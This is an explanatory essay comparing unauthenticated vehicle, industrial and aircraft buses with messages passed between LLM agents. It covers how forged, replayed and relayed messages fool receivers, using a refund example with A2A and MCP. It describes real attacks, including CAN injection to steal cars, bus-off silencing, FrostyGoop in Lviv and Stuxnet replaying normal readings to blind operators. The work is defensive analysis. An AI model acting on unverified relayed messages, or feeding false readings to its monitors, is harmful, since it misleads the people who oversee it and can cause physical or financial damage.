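# What unauthenticated vehicle, industrial and aircraft buses show about messages between AI agents

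## How messages travel on a machine bus and between AI agents

A bus is a shared wire or network that several devices use to exchange short messages. Cars, factories and aircraft depend on buses to carry measurements and commands, such as a wheel speed to the brake controller, an order to a pump to start, or an altitude to a cockpit display. Four of the best-known bus standards, CAN, Modbus, MIL-STD-1553 and ARINC 429, date from the 1970s and 1980s. All four assume that any device able to send on the bus can be trusted, which security engineers would now call a trusted-sender assumption.

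In a multi-agent system, several software agents that run on large language models work on one task by sending each other text. Some can act on what they receive by paying out money, changing files or placing orders. Like the brake controller, the receiving agent often has little evidence that a message is genuine beyond its correct format and its arrival on a channel that only other parts of the system should use. How similar the two cases are depends on what a message contains, who can write one and what the receiver checks before acting.

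### CAN: a label for the content, none for the sender

The Controller Area Network, or CAN, came from the German car supplier Robert Bosch, which began work on it in 1983 to save copper wiring. It links the small computers that run a car's engine, brakes, locks and lights. One message on a bus is a frame, with a fixed layout, and Bosch's *CAN Specification Version 2.0* (1991) gives the ordinary data frame these fields:

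| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Start of frame | 1 bit | Marks the beginning, so that the other units can synchronise |
| Identifier | 11 bits (29 in the extended format) | Names the kind of data and sets its priority |
| Request bit | 1 bit | Separates a frame with data from a request for data |
| Control | 6 bits | Gives the length of the data |
| Data | 0 to 8 bytes | Holds the content |
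| Checksum | 15 bits and a delimiter | Reveals accidental corruption |
| Acknowledgement | 2 bits | Lets receivers confirm an intact frame |
| End of frame | 7 bits | Marks the end |

Each frame carries an identifier that describes the meaning of its data, such as engine speed, but no address for the sender or receiver. Every unit on the wire receives the frame and uses the identifier to decide whether to act on it. This design is deliberate. Since no unit needs to know which others exist, a manufacturer can add one without changing the others' hardware or software. In practice, the car's designers assign each identifier to one unit, so a receiver can infer that an engine-speed frame came from the engine controller. But nothing in the frame enforces this convention.

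The identifier also sets a message's priority. When the bus is free, any unit may start to send. If two start together, each compares the bits it sends with the bits on the wire, where a 0 overrides a 1. If their identifiers first differ in the seventh bit, the unit that sends a 1 there detects a 0, stops, and tries again later, while the other continues without delay. A lower number therefore means a higher priority, as Texas Instruments puts it in a guide to the bus. An urgent message with a low identifier gets through quickly even on a busy wire that carries at most one megabit per second.

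In its introduction, Bosch promises real-time control "with a very high level of security", by which it means protection against faults. Units monitor their own transmissions, check the checksum and form of each frame, and repeat corrupted messages automatically. Defective units switch themselves off. These protections suited a network that runs next to an engine, surrounded by electrical noise, but they don't detect a false message sent by a unit that is working correctly.

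### Modbus and the two aircraft buses

Modbus, which dates from 1979, connects industrial equipment such as operators' screens, motor drives, sensors, and the programmable logic controllers that run machines and processes. A client sends requests, and a server, usually the device under control, replies. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) divides a request into four parts: an address that identifies the device, a one-byte function code that specifies the operation, a field for any data the operation needs, and an error check. On a serial line, a message can be up to 256 bytes long, with one byte for the address, two for the error check and up to 253 for the function code and data. The common operations read or write single bits and 16-bit registers, where a device stores its measurements, settings and outputs.

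The server checks that it supports the function code, then that the data address exists, then that the value is acceptable. If all three checks pass, it performs the operation and replies with the same function code. If one fails, it returns an error code. The checks cover only the contents of the request, and the only device address in the serial message is the server's own. The server therefore treats a request to open a valve the same way whether it comes from the control room or from a laptop on the same cable. The specification lists the ability of every type of device to start a remote operation as a strength of the protocol.

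When Modbus runs over Ethernet, a seven-byte header replaces the serial address and error check. The surrounding network packet contains a source address, but the server still makes the same three checks. A separate protocol in the Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* wraps the traditional messages in TLS, the encryption layer of the web, to authenticate both ends. Traditional Modbus works without this protocol.

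Military aircraft use a stricter arrangement. Under MIL-STD-1553, an American standard from 1973, a single bus controller runs the network, and up to 31 remote terminals, such as a radar or navigation unit, transmit only when commanded. The controller sends a command word containing the terminal's address, a bit for "send" or "receive", a subaddress for the data, and a word count. A terminal commanded to send replies with a status word and then the data. A terminal that receives data acknowledges it with a status word, unless the controller has broadcast to all terminals, in which case none reply. Curtiss-Wright's *Intro to MIL STD 1553 bus* (2017) lists ten message types, including transfers between two terminals at the controller's command. According to a programming exercise from MIT, each word is twenty bits long, with sixteen bits for data and a parity bit at the end. The sender sets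 the parity bit to make the number of ones odd.

The command word has a field for the terminal's address but not for the controller's. A terminal carries out commands because the aircraft's design allows only one device on the bus to issue them, but the terminal cannot check that this rule is being followed.

ARINC 429, the long-standing data bus of airliners, by contrast gives each transmitter its own pair of wires. Up to twenty receivers can listen on that pair but cannot transmit on it, so a device that needs to reply must have a second pair. Each 32-bit word has a parity bit and an eight-bit label that names the content, much as a CAN identifier does. The wiring identifies the sender. An altitude on the air-data computer's pair comes from that computer because nothing else is connected to the transmitting end. Of the four designs, this one gives a receiver the best grounds for trusting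 a message, but only while the wiring stays as installed and the transmitter has not been compromised.

The designers of these buses had priorities other than authentication. CAN saves wire and keeps delays short. Modbus is simple enough for equipment from rival makers to work together, which largely explains why it is still used. In MIL-STD-1553, a controller schedules the messages so that their timing is predictable. ARINC 429's one-way links make it easy to show a regulator what a fault could do. Cryptography would have added bytes and processing time, working against all of these aims, to solve a problem that hardly anyone had. The manufacturer or a mechanic installed each device, and the car body, factory fence or airframe kept outsiders away from the bus.

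In *CAIBA*, a proposal for authenticating CAN senders, Wagner, Basels and colleagues (2025) trace the car's troubles to its wireless connections, because CAN's designers assumed a physically isolated vehicle. The frame format did not change when cars gained these connections. Physical isolation also has gaps, and in 2022 thieves stole a car through its CAN wiring.

### One approval on its way through several agents

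Agent messages have no such settled format, and many systems pass text between agents inside one program. Two protocols have become common where agents from different makers must work together. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides agent communication into three stages: between user and agent, between agents, and between an agent and its environment. A2A carries messages between agents, while MCP connects an agent to tools and data. In a restaurant example from *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026), the manager's agent reads the stock system through MCP and negotiates with suppliers' agents through A2A.

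For example, a customer asks an online shop to refund a broken lamp. An orchestrating agent splits the request into parts and hands them to other agents. (*MCP vs A2A*, from Auth0, which sells login services, describes the usual pattern: the orchestrator reads what other agents offer, sends requests to several in parallel, and assembles the results.) A records agent searches the support tickets and finds a note from Ruth Keller, a shift manager. It reports this to a relay, an agent that passes on, and may rewrite, what another agent wrote. The relay condenses the report into one sentence for the payments agent: Ruth Keller approved a $120 refund for this order. The payments agent must then decide whether to pay.

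If these agents use A2A, they work with the four kinds of object listed in *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). An agent card is a public file that describes an agent's skills, its network address and the login it requires. A task is a unit of work with a state, such as "working" or "completed". A message carries the conversation, and an artifact is what the task produced. The relay's sentence would travel in a message. According to Google Cloud's *Message* reference page, a message contains its own identifier, identifiers for the conversation and the task, a role, and the content.

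The role shows only which side of the exchange sent a message, not who the sender is. In the definitions that Google published in May 2025, it has two values, "user" and "agent", and the requesting side is the "user" even when it is software. So when the relay opens a task with the payments agent, its message has the role "user" although no human wrote it. Evidence of identity comes from the connection. The message travels over an encrypted web link, and the client presents whatever credential the card specifies, often an access token.

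That evidence covers one hop, so the payments agent can establish only that the relay connected to it. It receives no credential from the records agent, and Ruth Keller appears only as a name in the text. The payments agent also cannot inspect what is behind the relay, because A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. As Ghumare explains, a client gets a card, a task number and a series of states, but cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plan.

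Some systems use a shared transcript instead of direct messages. Every agent reads the transcript before its next step and adds to it. This design is the closest to CAN, because one participant writes, all of them read, and each decides what concerns it. The program that runs the transcript can record who wrote each entry, but the model commonly receives the author's name as text beside the entry, in the same stream as its data and instructions.

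Finally, the payments agent calls a tool, an ordinary program that moves the money. In the July 2026 version of MCP, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced on its blog, each call carries the tool's name, the arguments, and the client program's name and version. Every call repeats these details because the new version has no sessions and handles each request separately. The operation and the tool's name also appear in the request's outer header, so a gateway (a device or program that joins two networks and decides what may cross) can act on them without reading the rest of the request.

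The call for the lamp consists mainly of a refund operation, an order number and the amount, 120. The client's name identifies the payments program. Ruth Keller's approval, if included at all, is a remark in one of the arguments. After a long conversation, the message is mainly an operation, a target and a value, which a Modbus write also contains.

### Five questions for a receiver

When people ask whether a message "can be trusted", they tend to combine several doubts. A receiver can ask five separate questions, each with a definite meaning in the case of the lamp.

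1. **Who sent this?** Did the sentence come from the relay, or from something that presented itself as the relay?
2. **Was it changed?** Did the relay write $120, or $20?
3. **Is it new?** Or is this last week's approval, genuine at the time and already paid out?
4. **Is the sender allowed to ask?** May this relay request refunds, and may a shift manager approve one of $120?
5. **Is it true?** Did Ruth Keller approve anything?

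Answering one of these questions says little about the others. Spoofing, sending a message that appears to come from someone else, works when the receiver can't check who sent it. Replay, sending a genuine old message again so that the receiver accepts it as new, works even when the sender's name and every word are correct. An agent relaying a message may have valid credentials but have misread the ticket, and the receiver can catch that error only by checking whether the message is true. Likewise, a brake controller on a bus may know for certain which sensor sent a wheel speed, but the speed may be wrong because the sensor is broken.

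### What a checksum, a MAC and a signature can settle

The bus designs above do include a check on every message, and it is easy to take it for a security measure. CAN's checksum comes from a division. The sender treats the bits of the frame up to the end of the data as the coefficients of a polynomial M(x), shifts it by fifteen places, and divides by a fixed polynomial G(x), with all arithmetic on the coefficients modulo 2. The remainder is the checksum:

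R(x) = x¹⁵ · M(x) mod G(x)

The receiver repeats the division and compares. Against noise this works extremely well. By Bosch's figures it catches any odd number of wrong bits, up to five scattered errors, and any burst shorter than fifteen bits. With the other error checks in place, fewer than one corrupted message in twenty billion slips through. (A lone parity bit, as on the aircraft buses, is far weaker, since two wrong bits cancel out.)

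The checksum settles none of the five questions when there is an attacker, because a match rules out only accidental corruption on the wire. G(x) is in the published specification and the calculation uses no secret, so anyone who writes a false frame or alters a real one can compute a correct checksum for it. In practice, the bus hardware automatically adds a correct checksum to whatever it sends.

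A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Sender and receiver share the key k, and the sender attaches the tag t = MAC(k, m) to the message m. The receiver computes the tag again from the message that arrived and checks that the two match. An attacker without the key can do little better than guess, and a guess at an n-bit tag has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being right. A valid tag therefore shows that a holder of the key made the message and that nobody without the key has changed it since.

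When only two units share a key, a valid tag identifies the sender, because the receiver did not write the message itself. On a bus where many units must read the same frame, the designer may give them all one key. A valid tag then shows only that some unit with the key made it, since any unit that can check a tag can also make one. One compromised unit can therefore pass itself off as any other in the group, and Wagner and colleagues built their proposal around this weakness.

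Digital signatures remove the symmetry because the signer keeps a private key that makes tags, while everyone else has a public key that can only check them. A valid signature therefore points to one signer, however many receivers there are. But signatures don't fit in a classic CAN frame, which holds eight bytes of data, since Wagner and colleagues put them at 32 bytes or more. Agent messages run to whole paragraphs, so an extra 32 bytes is negligible, and lack of room is not what keeps signatures out of agent systems.

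Neither a MAC nor a signature shows by itself that a message is new, because last week's approval still has a valid tag. The sender must include a counter, a timestamp or a number used once in the protected message, and the receiver must reject messages that it has already accepted or that are too old. Authentication doesn't establish permission either. In the second part of the A2A guide, Ghumare makes this point about signed agent cards, where a client verifies the signature and then decides separately whether it should give work to the organisation behind the key.

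The remaining question is whether the message is true, which is harder to check for the lamp than for a wheel speed. If the relay signs its message, the payments agent can be sure that the relay wrote that Ruth Keller approved $120, but not that she approved it. She could sign an approval herself, with the order, the amount and the date in it, and that would be much better evidence. But a signature covers an exact sequence of bytes. A2A's rules for signed cards fix the order of the fields and the spacing before anyone signs, because a stray space would make the check fail. If the relay condenses Ruth Keller's note into a sentence, it produces a new message that her signature does not cover. The relay can attach her original, or it can sign the summary itself, in which case the payments agent must again trust the relay.

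## Forged messages on vehicle buses

On a CAN bus, only convention reserves each identifier for one electronic control unit (ECU). Standard CAN hardware keeps no list of the identifiers its ECU may use, so any ECU can send under any identifier. If someone changed the radio's software to label its frames as engine speed, the radio's CAN hardware would send them like any others.

An ordinary receiver can't tell which unit sent a frame. All the units share one pair of wires, so a frame from the radio arrives in the same way as a frame from the engine controller. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, describes monitors that identify a sender by small differences in the signal's voltage or timing. It also describes attackers who imitate or distort those differences. An ordinary receiver has no such monitor, and its CAN hardware passes on little more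 than the identifier and the data.

Adding a field that identifies the sender would not prevent forgery. J1939, a protocol that trucks run on top of CAN, has such a field, and Serag and colleagues cite several papers in which the attacker filled in a false address. They classify attackers by how much of a unit's hardware the attacker controls. The weakest kind controls only the software of one ordinary unit, possibly remotely, and obeys every rule of the bus, but can still impersonate other units.

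The real engine controller is better placed than the other units to detect a forgery, because it also receives what is on the wire and can check for frames that have its own label but that it did not send. Researchers have built defences on this idea, but ordinary units don't make this check.

### Experiments on two cars

Koscher, Czeskis, Roesner and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, tested what an attacker with access to the CAN bus could do to a production car. They bought two 2009 cars of the same make and model to check that their results were not peculiar to one vehicle, and wrote a program to read and send CAN frames. They first studied individual control units on a laboratory bench, then the whole car on jack stands, and finally the car as it was driven on the runway of a disused airport. For the road tests, they plugged a laptop into the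 car's diagnostic port, the socket that mechanics use, and controlled the laptop by radio from a second car.

With the car standing still, researchers used forged frames to control its radio, instrument panel, door locks, horn, wipers, lights and heating. They made the panel show a false speed and fuel level, and they stopped the engine. The frames still worked as intended when the car was driven on a runway at up to 40 miles per hour. One command released the brakes, and the driver could not slow the car no matter how hard they pressed the pedal. Another locked the brakes unevenly, which could have been dangerous at a higher speed.

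Many of these results, including those with the brakes, came from diagnostic commands, which let mechanics test one part at a time. The brake controller could not identify the sender of a command. It also ran a workshop test while the car was moving, when it should have rejected that command from any sender.

The team named five weaknesses of the network:

- Every unit receives every frame, so an attacker on the bus can study all the traffic.
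- The priority rules let one unit keep the others from sending.
- Frames have no field that authenticates the sender.
- The access control that guards sensitive functions is weak.
- Diagnostic commands and software updates give great power to whoever can send them.

The fourth weakness is in the check a unit makes before it accepts new software. The unit sends a challenge and expects the right 16-bit response, so there are 65,536 possibilities. If the unit allows one attempt every ten seconds, an attacker can try them all in about seven and a half days. The challenge was also fixed, so the correct response never changed.

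Under the standard that applied to these cars, a unit should refuse an order to stop communicating if obeying would be unsafe, for instance while the car is moving. When the researchers sent that order on the runway, some units obeyed it anyway.

These experiments began with a laptop already in the car, but an attacker may not need physical access. Serag and colleagues list routes into the network through phone apps, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and cellular links, and in 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over its cellular connection. The objection that anyone who can reach the diagnostic port can also cut a brake line is therefore weaker now than it was in 2010. It also doesn't apply to car thieves, who have physical access but don't want to damage the car.

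### The theft of a Toyota RAV4

In 2022 Ian Tabor, a British car-security researcher, found his Toyota RAV4 damaged outside his home near London, with the wiring pulled out of a headlight in what looked like vandalism. A few weeks later the car was stolen, and then a neighbour's Land Cruiser disappeared too. *Hackers Are Stealing Cars by Injecting Code Into Headlight Wiring* (Stumpf, 2023) describes how Tabor used Toyota's phone app to look up the car's fault codes. The car had sent a burst of them just before the theft, including one for the computer that controls the exterior lights.

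Tabor suspected the CAN bus and searched the dark web, where he found sellers of theft devices for many makes of car. He bought one for Toyota and Lexus models, which was housed in a portable speaker case. Its parts cost about $10, according to Stumpf, though such devices sold for as much as $5,400. Tabor took it apart with Ken Tindell, the chief technology officer of Canis Automotive Labs, which develops security products for CAN.

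*The CAN Injection attack* (Tindell, 2023) explains how thieves stole a car by forging messages on its CAN bus. The owner's key and the car's smart-key unit communicate by radio, using sophisticated cryptography. Once the smart-key unit has checked the key, it reports the result to the door unit and the engine controller over the CAN bus, in frames that had no protection. The thieves connected their device to the bus at the headlight and sent frames that looked like the smart-key unit's. A gateway passed these frames on to the engine's part of the network. The doors unlocked and the immobiliser released the engine, which let the thieves drive away.

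The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes the flaw similarly. According to its entry *CVE-2023-29389* (2023), 2021 RAV4s "automatically trust messages from other ECUs", and the forged message is "Key is validated".

The engine controller took no part in the cryptographic exchange between the key and the car. It acted on a report that the smart-key unit had checked the key, and the report included nothing that could confirm it, such as part of the key's own response or a tag that only the smart-key unit could have made. The thieves therefore did not have to break the cryptography, and a stronger cipher in the key would have made no difference. SlashGear's *This Headlight Hack Makes Toyotas Easy Pickings For Thieves* quotes an interview in which Tindell said the message passes through "a gateway device that just believes it". The engine network also accepts the message without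 checking it.

The payments agent in the refund example has the same problem. Even if Ruth Keller logged in with the best security available before she approved the refund, the agent receives only a sentence reporting her approval.

Tindell calls the RAV4's design "perimeter defense", meaning that Toyota protected the outer edge of the system and assumed that nothing hostile could get past it. But a headlight connector inside that edge could be reached by removing a panel. Toyota GB, the company's British arm, disputes that the security systems were the main problem. It attributes the thefts more to a rise in criminal gangs, which it dates to 2019–2020. Gangs explain the motive, but the company also says a change to its vehicle platform ended this kind of theft on new models, which suggests that the design played a significant part.

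### Replayed frames

An attacker can misuse a frame without understanding it. A CAN frame has no field for a time or a sequence number, so a recording of a genuine "unlock" frame is identical to a new one, and the door unit will act on it a month later. Koscher and colleagues recorded the traffic while they used a control, then sent frames back and varied them. They learned to operate the radio, the instrument panel and several body functions this way. The method was less useful for the engine and brakes, because the relevant commands do not appear in normal driving.

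Some manufacturers put a small counter in the data bytes so that a receiver can detect lost or stuck messages. The counter offers little protection against an attacker, who can read the last value on the bus and send a forged message with the next one. It shows that a message is new only if producing a valid frame requires a secret key that the attacker doesn't have.

Replay can also defeat a check that uses a secret. Serag and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers recorded the login messages of an ordinary diagnostic tool and later replayed them to gain access to some units. This works when a unit accepts the same secret each time. Koscher's cars were open to the same attack because their challenge was fixed, so one recorded response would remain correct for the life of the unit.

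### Silencing an honest sender

Many CAN messages repeat several times a second, so forged frames often arrive mixed with genuine ones. If an attacker reports a speed of zero and the real sensor reports 50, the receiver gets both values in turn. The attacker can avoid this conflict by silencing the real sensor. Two features that the designers added to make CAN dependable can be used to do this.

The first is priority, which goes to messages with lower identifiers. No rule limits how often one unit may go first. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025), a survey of ways to detect attacks, describes attackers who flood the bus with low identifiers until other units can no longer do their work. A flood with the lowest possible identifier blocks everyone, but Serag and colleagues point out that a flood with an identifier from the middle of the range blocks only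 the less urgent messages.

The second is error handling. CAN's designers wanted a defective unit to remove itself before it could disrupt the others, so each unit keeps a count of its own failures. The limits that Serag and colleagues give are these:

| Unit's error count | State | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 127 | Error active | It sends normally and can interrupt a faulty frame |
| 128 to 255 | Error passive | It sends under stricter rules and can no longer interrupt others |
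| Transmit count above 255 | Bus off | It stops taking part |

Each failed transmission adds 8 to the transmit count. A unit that starts at zero becomes error passive after 16 failures in a row (16 × 8 = 128) and disconnects from the bus after 32 (32 × 8 = 256).

A unit compares what it sends with what is on the wire and counts an error against itself if they differ. This is reasonable when the likely causes are a bad chip or a loose connector, but the unit cannot tell its own defect from deliberate interference. An attacker can therefore repeatedly disturb a healthy unit's frames until its error count is high enough that it switches itself off. *Concealing CAN Message Sequences to Prevent Schedule-based Bus-off Attacks* (2023) describes a version of this bus-off attack that needs no hardware beyond a compromised unit already in the car, whose software determines the timing of a safety-critical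 message by monitoring the bus.

The method can disable a whole car. *Who Killed My Parked Car?* (2018) describes an attack that causes errors for every unit that is awake, so that all of them shut down. One of these units receives the signal from the owner's key, and while that unit is off the bus, the owner cannot open or start the car.

The device from the RAV4 theft silenced other units more crudely, by overriding their signals on the wire. When those units tried to send, they read back the wrong bits, counted errors and disconnected from the bus, which probably explains the burst of fault codes that Tabor found. Tindell considers this ability to override signals the device's most important property. Some security hardware destroys forged frames by signalling an error during transmission, but the device overrides that signal too. In his view, the only remaining defences are cryptographic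 protection of the frames and a gateway that separates exposed wiring from the rest, which fails if the thief reaches the trusted side.

Researchers have paid much less attention to attackers blocking messages than to attackers forging them. Serag and colleagues reviewed 107 papers with defences. In 88 of them the defence mainly protects the integrity of messages, and in 5 it mainly protects availability, the assurance that messages get through. Yet they rate four of the seven kinds of attack on availability as highly replicable, meaning that the weakness is in the CAN standard, the attack is not very difficult, and an attacker can launch it remotely. Message authentication does not protect availability, because it only lets a receiver check the frames that arrive.

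### Thefts and makers' responses up to 2026

Thieves still use the headlight route. *AutoGuardX* (2025), a paper proposing a security framework for connected cars, calls it increasingly common. Its reach beyond Toyota is less certain. Sellers advertise devices for Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and many other makes, but criminals' advertisements are weak evidence. SlashGear also describes a video from Viper, a car alarm company, in which a mock thief takes a Ford F-150 in seconds through its headlight wiring.

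In the largest recent case, Queensland Police allege that a syndicate stole 60 Toyotas in Brisbane, Australia, between October and December 2025, according to 4X4 Australia. CarExpert's *How Toyota plans to combat widespread theft of its vehicles* reports that the cars were LandCruisers and Prados worth about A$8 million, and that the thieves got in through the CAN bus and disabled Toyota's satellite tracking. Police made seven arrests and laid 380 charges.

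Theft statistics are harder to interpret. Leigh (2026), in *Toyota LandCruiser and Prado immobiliser arrives as Victorian thefts jump 850%*, reports that increase for the two models in the state of Victoria since 2022, but the figure does not separate thefts that used forged CAN messages from other thefts. Thieves there also reprogram cars by connecting a device to the diagnostic port. Victoria Police, in *Warning to car owners as technology fuels surge in thefts*, advises owners to lock that port, which does not protect the wires behind a headlight.

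In Britain, Toyota GB added security hardware to new cars of the most targeted Lexus models in October 2021 and Toyota models in October 2022. In a statement, it reports a "significant drop" in thefts of those models but gives no numbers. For older cars, it offered a protective plate that blocks access to the wiring, which RAV4 owners had to pay for. It also promised further security hardware for some older models but did not disclose how it would work. Two owners commented below the statement that their cars had been stolen despite the plate. These reports are anecdotal, but the bus still doesn't authenticate messages when a plate is fitted. There was no recall, because British rules reserve recalls for defects that could injure someone.

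In January 2026 Toyota Australia said it had identified the thieves' devices with the help of police and had improved the security of several models in 2025. Torquecafe noted that the company did not explain the changes. Toyota also called for a ban on devices made for theft. In September it began to sell a second immobiliser for LandCruiser 300s and Prado 250s built before the upgrade. Carscoops' *Toyota's Answer To Rising Land Cruiser Thefts Will Cost You $1,249* (2026) puts the price at A$1,735 and the fitting time at about five hours. With the immobiliser fitted, the car will not start unless a separate fob is in range, and a siren with its own battery sounds even if a thief cuts the main power.

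Toyota has not published how the second immobiliser stops the engine, so it is unclear whether this removes the original weakness. If the immobiliser physically interrupts a circuit that the engine needs, a thief cannot bypass it with a forged message. If it checks the fob and then reports the result over the CAN bus, it repeats the design that failed in the RAV4, unless the report is protected against forgery. It is also unclear which cars Toyota meant when it told Carscoops that it was "not aware" of thefts with sophisticated devices in Australia "on this range of vehicles". The phrase may refer only to cars with the 2025 upgrade. If it includes older cars, the statement conflicts with the police account and with Toyota's own statement in January.

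A newer bus would not be enough to fix the problem either. Serag and colleagues examined CAN FD and CAN XL, which extend CAN, and 10BASE-T1S, a form of Ethernet in which several units can share a cable. Most of the causes of CAN's weaknesses also apply to these buses, because those causes lie in sharing a single channel or in the way vehicles are built. None of the gaps they found in CAN's defences has a cause unique to CAN. They also conclude that CAN is easier to secure than its reputation suggests.

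## Forged and replayed messages on industrial and aircraft networks

A carmaker chooses every unit on its bus, but the owner of a factory or heating system buys equipment from many makers over decades and often connects it with Modbus. A Modbus server checks only the content of a request, not who sent it, so anyone who can connect to the device can send it commands.

### Why a Modbus device obeys any client

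The designers of Modbus relied on the network to ensure that messages came from legitimate senders. Clark and Chothia's *A Comparison of Security ICS Communication Protocols* explains that the makers of such protocols expected plants to be isolated, often with no outside connection, and considered the risk of a cyberattack negligible. That reasoning weakened when owners connected their plants to wider networks, including the internet, to monitor and run several sites together, and when attackers wrote malware that can reach a plant with no network connection.

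Clark and Chothia test industrial protocols for two kinds of authenticity. A protocol provides "non-injective agreement" if, whenever a controller accepts a command as coming from a certain client, that client did send that command. "Injective agreement" also requires the controller to accept a command no more than once for each time the client sent it, which rules out replay. They call non-injective agreement the crucial property for industrial control, since a controller that accepts a forged or altered command can move machinery.

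Traditional Modbus doesn't authenticate messages or check that they are new. Over Ethernet, each request carries a number, but the server only copies it into the reply so that the client can match the two. Hoffman (2020), in *Vulnerabilities on the Wire*, lists replay and unauthenticated commands among the weaknesses of Modbus and similar protocols, and expects plants to use them for many more years because industrial components last so long. Few plants have adopted the version of Modbus that runs over TLS.

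An attacker who can send commands to a device still has to know which commands to send. The register number in a write request doesn't show whether the register holds a temperature limit or a fan speed. To find out, the attacker needs the plant's documentation, a copy of the device to experiment on, or time to watch the traffic. Replaying recorded messages reduces this work, as it does on CAN.

### The heating outage in Lviv

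Late on 22 January 2024, attackers began to disrupt a municipal heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, that supplied more than 600 apartment buildings. Repairs took almost two days, in temperatures below freezing. The main public account is *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (2024), which draws on details from the Security Service of Ukraine. Graham, Ahlers and O’Meara wrote it for Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks.

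Dragos had found the malware, FrostyGoop, in April 2024 and concluded that the attackers had used it in Lviv. Dragos counted it as the ninth malware made for industrial control systems and the first to cause a physical effect through Modbus. The operator supplies the target's address, the registers and the values. FrostyGoop then connects to the device, sends ordinary Modbus requests to read registers or write to one or a block of them, and records the replies. It uses a Modbus library that anyone can download. Antivirus products did not flag it when Dragos found it.

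In Lviv, the attackers sent the commands to ENCO controllers, which regulate heating and hot water. According to Graham and colleagues, the commands caused the controllers to report inaccurate measurements, which made the heating system run incorrectly and left customers without heat. The attackers also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked the monitoring functions the company relied on, so its staff could no longer see what the equipment was doing. They did not try to destroy the controllers.

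The attackers had been preparing for months. They may have entered in April 2023 through a vulnerability in an internet-facing router. Within days they had installed a tool that let them return, and in November and December they stole user credentials. The company had not adequately separated the router, four management servers and the heating controllers from one another. Fixed network routes let the attackers send Modbus commands from their own computers directly to the controllers.

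The attack succeeded partly because the protocol gave the controllers no way to distinguish these commands from the company's own. The other cause was network access, as the attackers had been inside the network for about nine months and had a clear path to the equipment. The firmware change is harder to attribute to either cause, because FrostyGoop's three operations only read and write registers. The attackers probably changed the firmware by some other means, which the controllers should also have refused.

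Authentication might not have prevented the outage. It would have stopped commands from the attackers' own computers, but the attackers held stolen credentials, and with control of a management server they might have sent commands that carried a valid tag. Better network separation has a similar limit, because some management server must be able to reach the controllers. Still, either measure would have forced the attackers to take over a particular machine first, which is harder and gives defenders another chance to notice.

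The link between FrostyGoop and the outage is Dragos's assessment, but it is well supported. A settings file associated with the malware contained the address of an ENCO controller that was exposed to the internet. Dragos infers from this, with moderate confidence, that someone had used FrostyGoop against such controllers before Lviv. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that the malware works from inside a breached network, or from outside if the device is reachable. Dragos reported in 2024 that more than 46,000 industrial devices using Modbus were exposed to the internet worldwide.

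### Water plants and exposed controllers in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented cases since Lviv are malware that does not yet work and a campaign whose reported damage came mainly from altered control programs.

The ZionSiphon malware targets Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. According to The Hacker News (2026), someone uploaded the first known sample on 29 June 2025, days after the war between Israel and Iran that month. The security company Darktrace analysed it and found functions for sabotaging chlorine and pressure controls. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Malware Targets Unique Elements of Industrial Control Systems* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who cites Darktrace's finding that the Modbus part is fully implemented. The program is meant to act only if it finds both an Israeli network address and signs of water treatment. But a flaw makes the sample ineffective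 for now, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Inside ZionSiphon*, so it is evidence of intent rather than of an attack on a plant.

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other US agencies, describes a campaign that has caused disruptions at water, energy and government organisations since at least March 2026. The attackers looked for programmable logic controllers reachable from the internet. They connected to them using the manufacturers' own programming software, copied the control programs, and changed or deleted parts of them. At one site, the altered program kept the logic that later stages needed but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

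Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning to the operators. The attackers also manipulated the data on operators' screens. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss, which the FBI and its partners attribute to the altered programs and displays. Some of the hostile traffic used the standard Modbus port, but Schneider Electric's programming software uses the same port, so this doesn't establish that anyone wrote false values to registers.

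These controllers had the same weakness as those in Lviv, but it gave an attacker more power, because anyone who could reach them with the right software had the same access as the plant's engineer. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research that Palo Alto Networks published on 30 November. Over 18 months the group assembled servers and engineering software for several makes of controller, and it needed no previously unknown flaw to get in. The researchers don't report that any water became unsafe.

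A separate July 2026 notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency describes intruders who changed the network addresses of exposed Rockwell controllers and then turned on password protection and set the passwords, which the owners could have done themselves. Operators lost their view of the connected equipment, and in some cases the equipment stopped working.

### How Stuxnet replayed normal readings

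Falsifying what operators see is an older technique. Its best-known use was in Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control security, analysed a version that attacked the controllers protecting the centrifuges from excess pressure. The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure. Operators in the control room saw normal readings, and the alarm software received no abnormal ones.

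Replay attacks on cars send a recorded message to a device that acts on it, such as a door unit. Stuxnet instead played its recording to the people and programs monitoring the process. The recording did not itself move valves or damage centrifuges, but it let the damage build up before anyone intervened.

Stuxnet, which did not depend on Modbus, infected the Windows computers that engineers used to program Siemens controllers, and then the controllers themselves. Inside the controller, it intercepted the sensor inputs and gave the legitimate control program recorded readings instead. The genuine controller then sent the false report over its usual connection.

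The compromised controller would have held the key for any message authentication code on its link to the control room, so the code would have verified correctly. A timestamp would have exposed the replayed readings only if the sensor had added it and protected it with a key the controller did not have, and if the control room had checked it. A simpler safeguard is a second gauge whose reading reaches the operators without passing through the controller.

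### The 2019 alert on small aircraft

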